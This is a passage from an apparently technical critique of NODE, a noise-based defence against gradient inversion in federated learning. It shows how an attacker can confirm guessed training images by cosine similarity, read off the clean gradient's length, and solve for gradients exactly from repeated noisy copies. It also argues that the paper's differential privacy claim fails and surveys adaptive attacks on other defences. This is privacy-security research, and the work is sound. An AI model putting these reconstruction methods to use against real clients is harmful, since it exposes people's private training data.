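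Keeping the noise at a right angle to the true gradient does help an attacker who already has a guess. Because NODE adds no noise along the true gradient, the gradient of a correct guess has a cosine of exactly 0.2 with the client's update, apart from rounding. An unrelated guess has a cosine of zero, give or take about 0.0003, so the correct one stands out by more than 660 standard deviations. Plain noise of the same length would also make a correct guess obvious, with a cosine of 0.2 give or take 0.0003, but with NODE the attacker can confirm that a guess is exactly right without comparing it with others.

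NODE therefore gives no protection against an attacker who checks every image in a known dataset, a risk that Zhang and colleagues raise for earlier defences. The attacker may need to know only one image in a batch of 16. If the 16 gradients have equal lengths and are at right angles to one another, the known image's gradient has a cosine of 0.05 with the update, which is about 166 standard deviations above zero. Similar images that weren't in the batch would also score above zero, so that figure overstates how clear-cut the test is.

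An attacker without candidates has to search, and the poor reconstructions show that the tested attacks search badly under NODE, but the information may still be there. Plain noise of the same length in 11 million dimensions could let through up to about 324,000 bits, or 20,000 for each of 16 images, which is close to the raw size of a CIFAR-10 image.

NODE also gives away the length of the clean gradient, which is always α times the length of the update. For the neuron, the update's length is 38.7, and 0.2 × 38.7 is 7.7, the length of the true gradient. A long gradient suggests that the model handled the example badly. If the client sends the same gradient several times with fresh noise, each copy g′ also supplies an exact equation,

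g · g′ = α²‖g′‖².

Four copies are enough to solve for the neuron's four entries exactly, which averaging cannot do. For a large network, an attacker would need as many copies as there are parameters to solve exactly, so averaging is more practical.

### The claim of differential privacy

Ren and Zhang state that NODE has the same differential privacy budget as DP-SGD with a noise multiplier of √(1 − α²)/(αb), where b limits how much longer one example's gradient may be than the average gradient. This can't be right, because under differential privacy, removing one example can't rule out outcomes that were likely with it, and NODE's possible outcomes depend on the clean gradient itself. Every possible update has length 38.7 if the batch is the neuron's usual example and 21.2 if it is (0, 4, 1) with the right answer 12, so the server can tell from the length which of the two it was.

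The same problem arises whenever removing an example changes the gradient. Even if its length stays the same, the two sets of possible updates overlap so little that an update has zero probability of falling in the overlap. The guarantee then holds only with δ = 1, which permits any amount of leakage.

The proof's second mistake is to treat the length of the whole noise vector as the noise scale on each coordinate, an error similar to the missing d in Ren and Zhang's formula for the floor. With α = 0.2 and b = 1, the claimed noise multiplier is 4.9. Spreading that length over 11 million coordinates gives a multiplier of only 0.0015. Even ordinary Gaussian noise with that multiplier would give an ε of about 230,000 for a single release.

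A client could fix the first problem while losing almost no accuracy by adding noise in all directions, including along the gradient. But it would also have to clip each example's gradient and set the noise scale without looking at the private data. The result would be ordinary DP-SGD, which would need far more noise than NODE adds to reach a meaningful ε.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Ren and Zhang tested NODE against five standard attacks but did not adapt any of them to the defence. An adaptive attacker could train Mjölnir's diffusion model on gradients that NODE has perturbed, or use the known length and cosine to judge how close a reconstruction is.

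Other defences have failed once attackers adapted. Luo, Yau and Song (2025), in *SVDefense*, ran adaptive attacks on CENSOR, PRECODE and three defences that prune the gradient, using handwritten digits and the settings each defence's designers recommended. The attacks got past all five. Luo, Yau and Song left plain noise and Outpost out of that experiment because expectation over transformation doesn't help against either. With plain noise, the attacker would add simulated noise to the guess's gradient and average over many draws, but the simulated noise averages to zero, which leaves the guess's gradient unchanged and doesn't remove the noise the client added.

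That result rules out only one way of adapting and does not show that noise withstands adaptive attacks in general. An attacker can still weight entries by their noise, use a strong prior or average real copies. Luo and colleagues also tested a more powerful adaptive attacker, although they consider it less realistic.

Even serious adaptive testing can miss the attack that works. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) gives an example from model inversion, which reconstructs training data from a finished model. The designers of the NegLS defence tried attacks with different loss functions and different learning rates, but they did not combine a higher learning rate with the cross-entropy loss. The defence was much more vulnerable to that combination.
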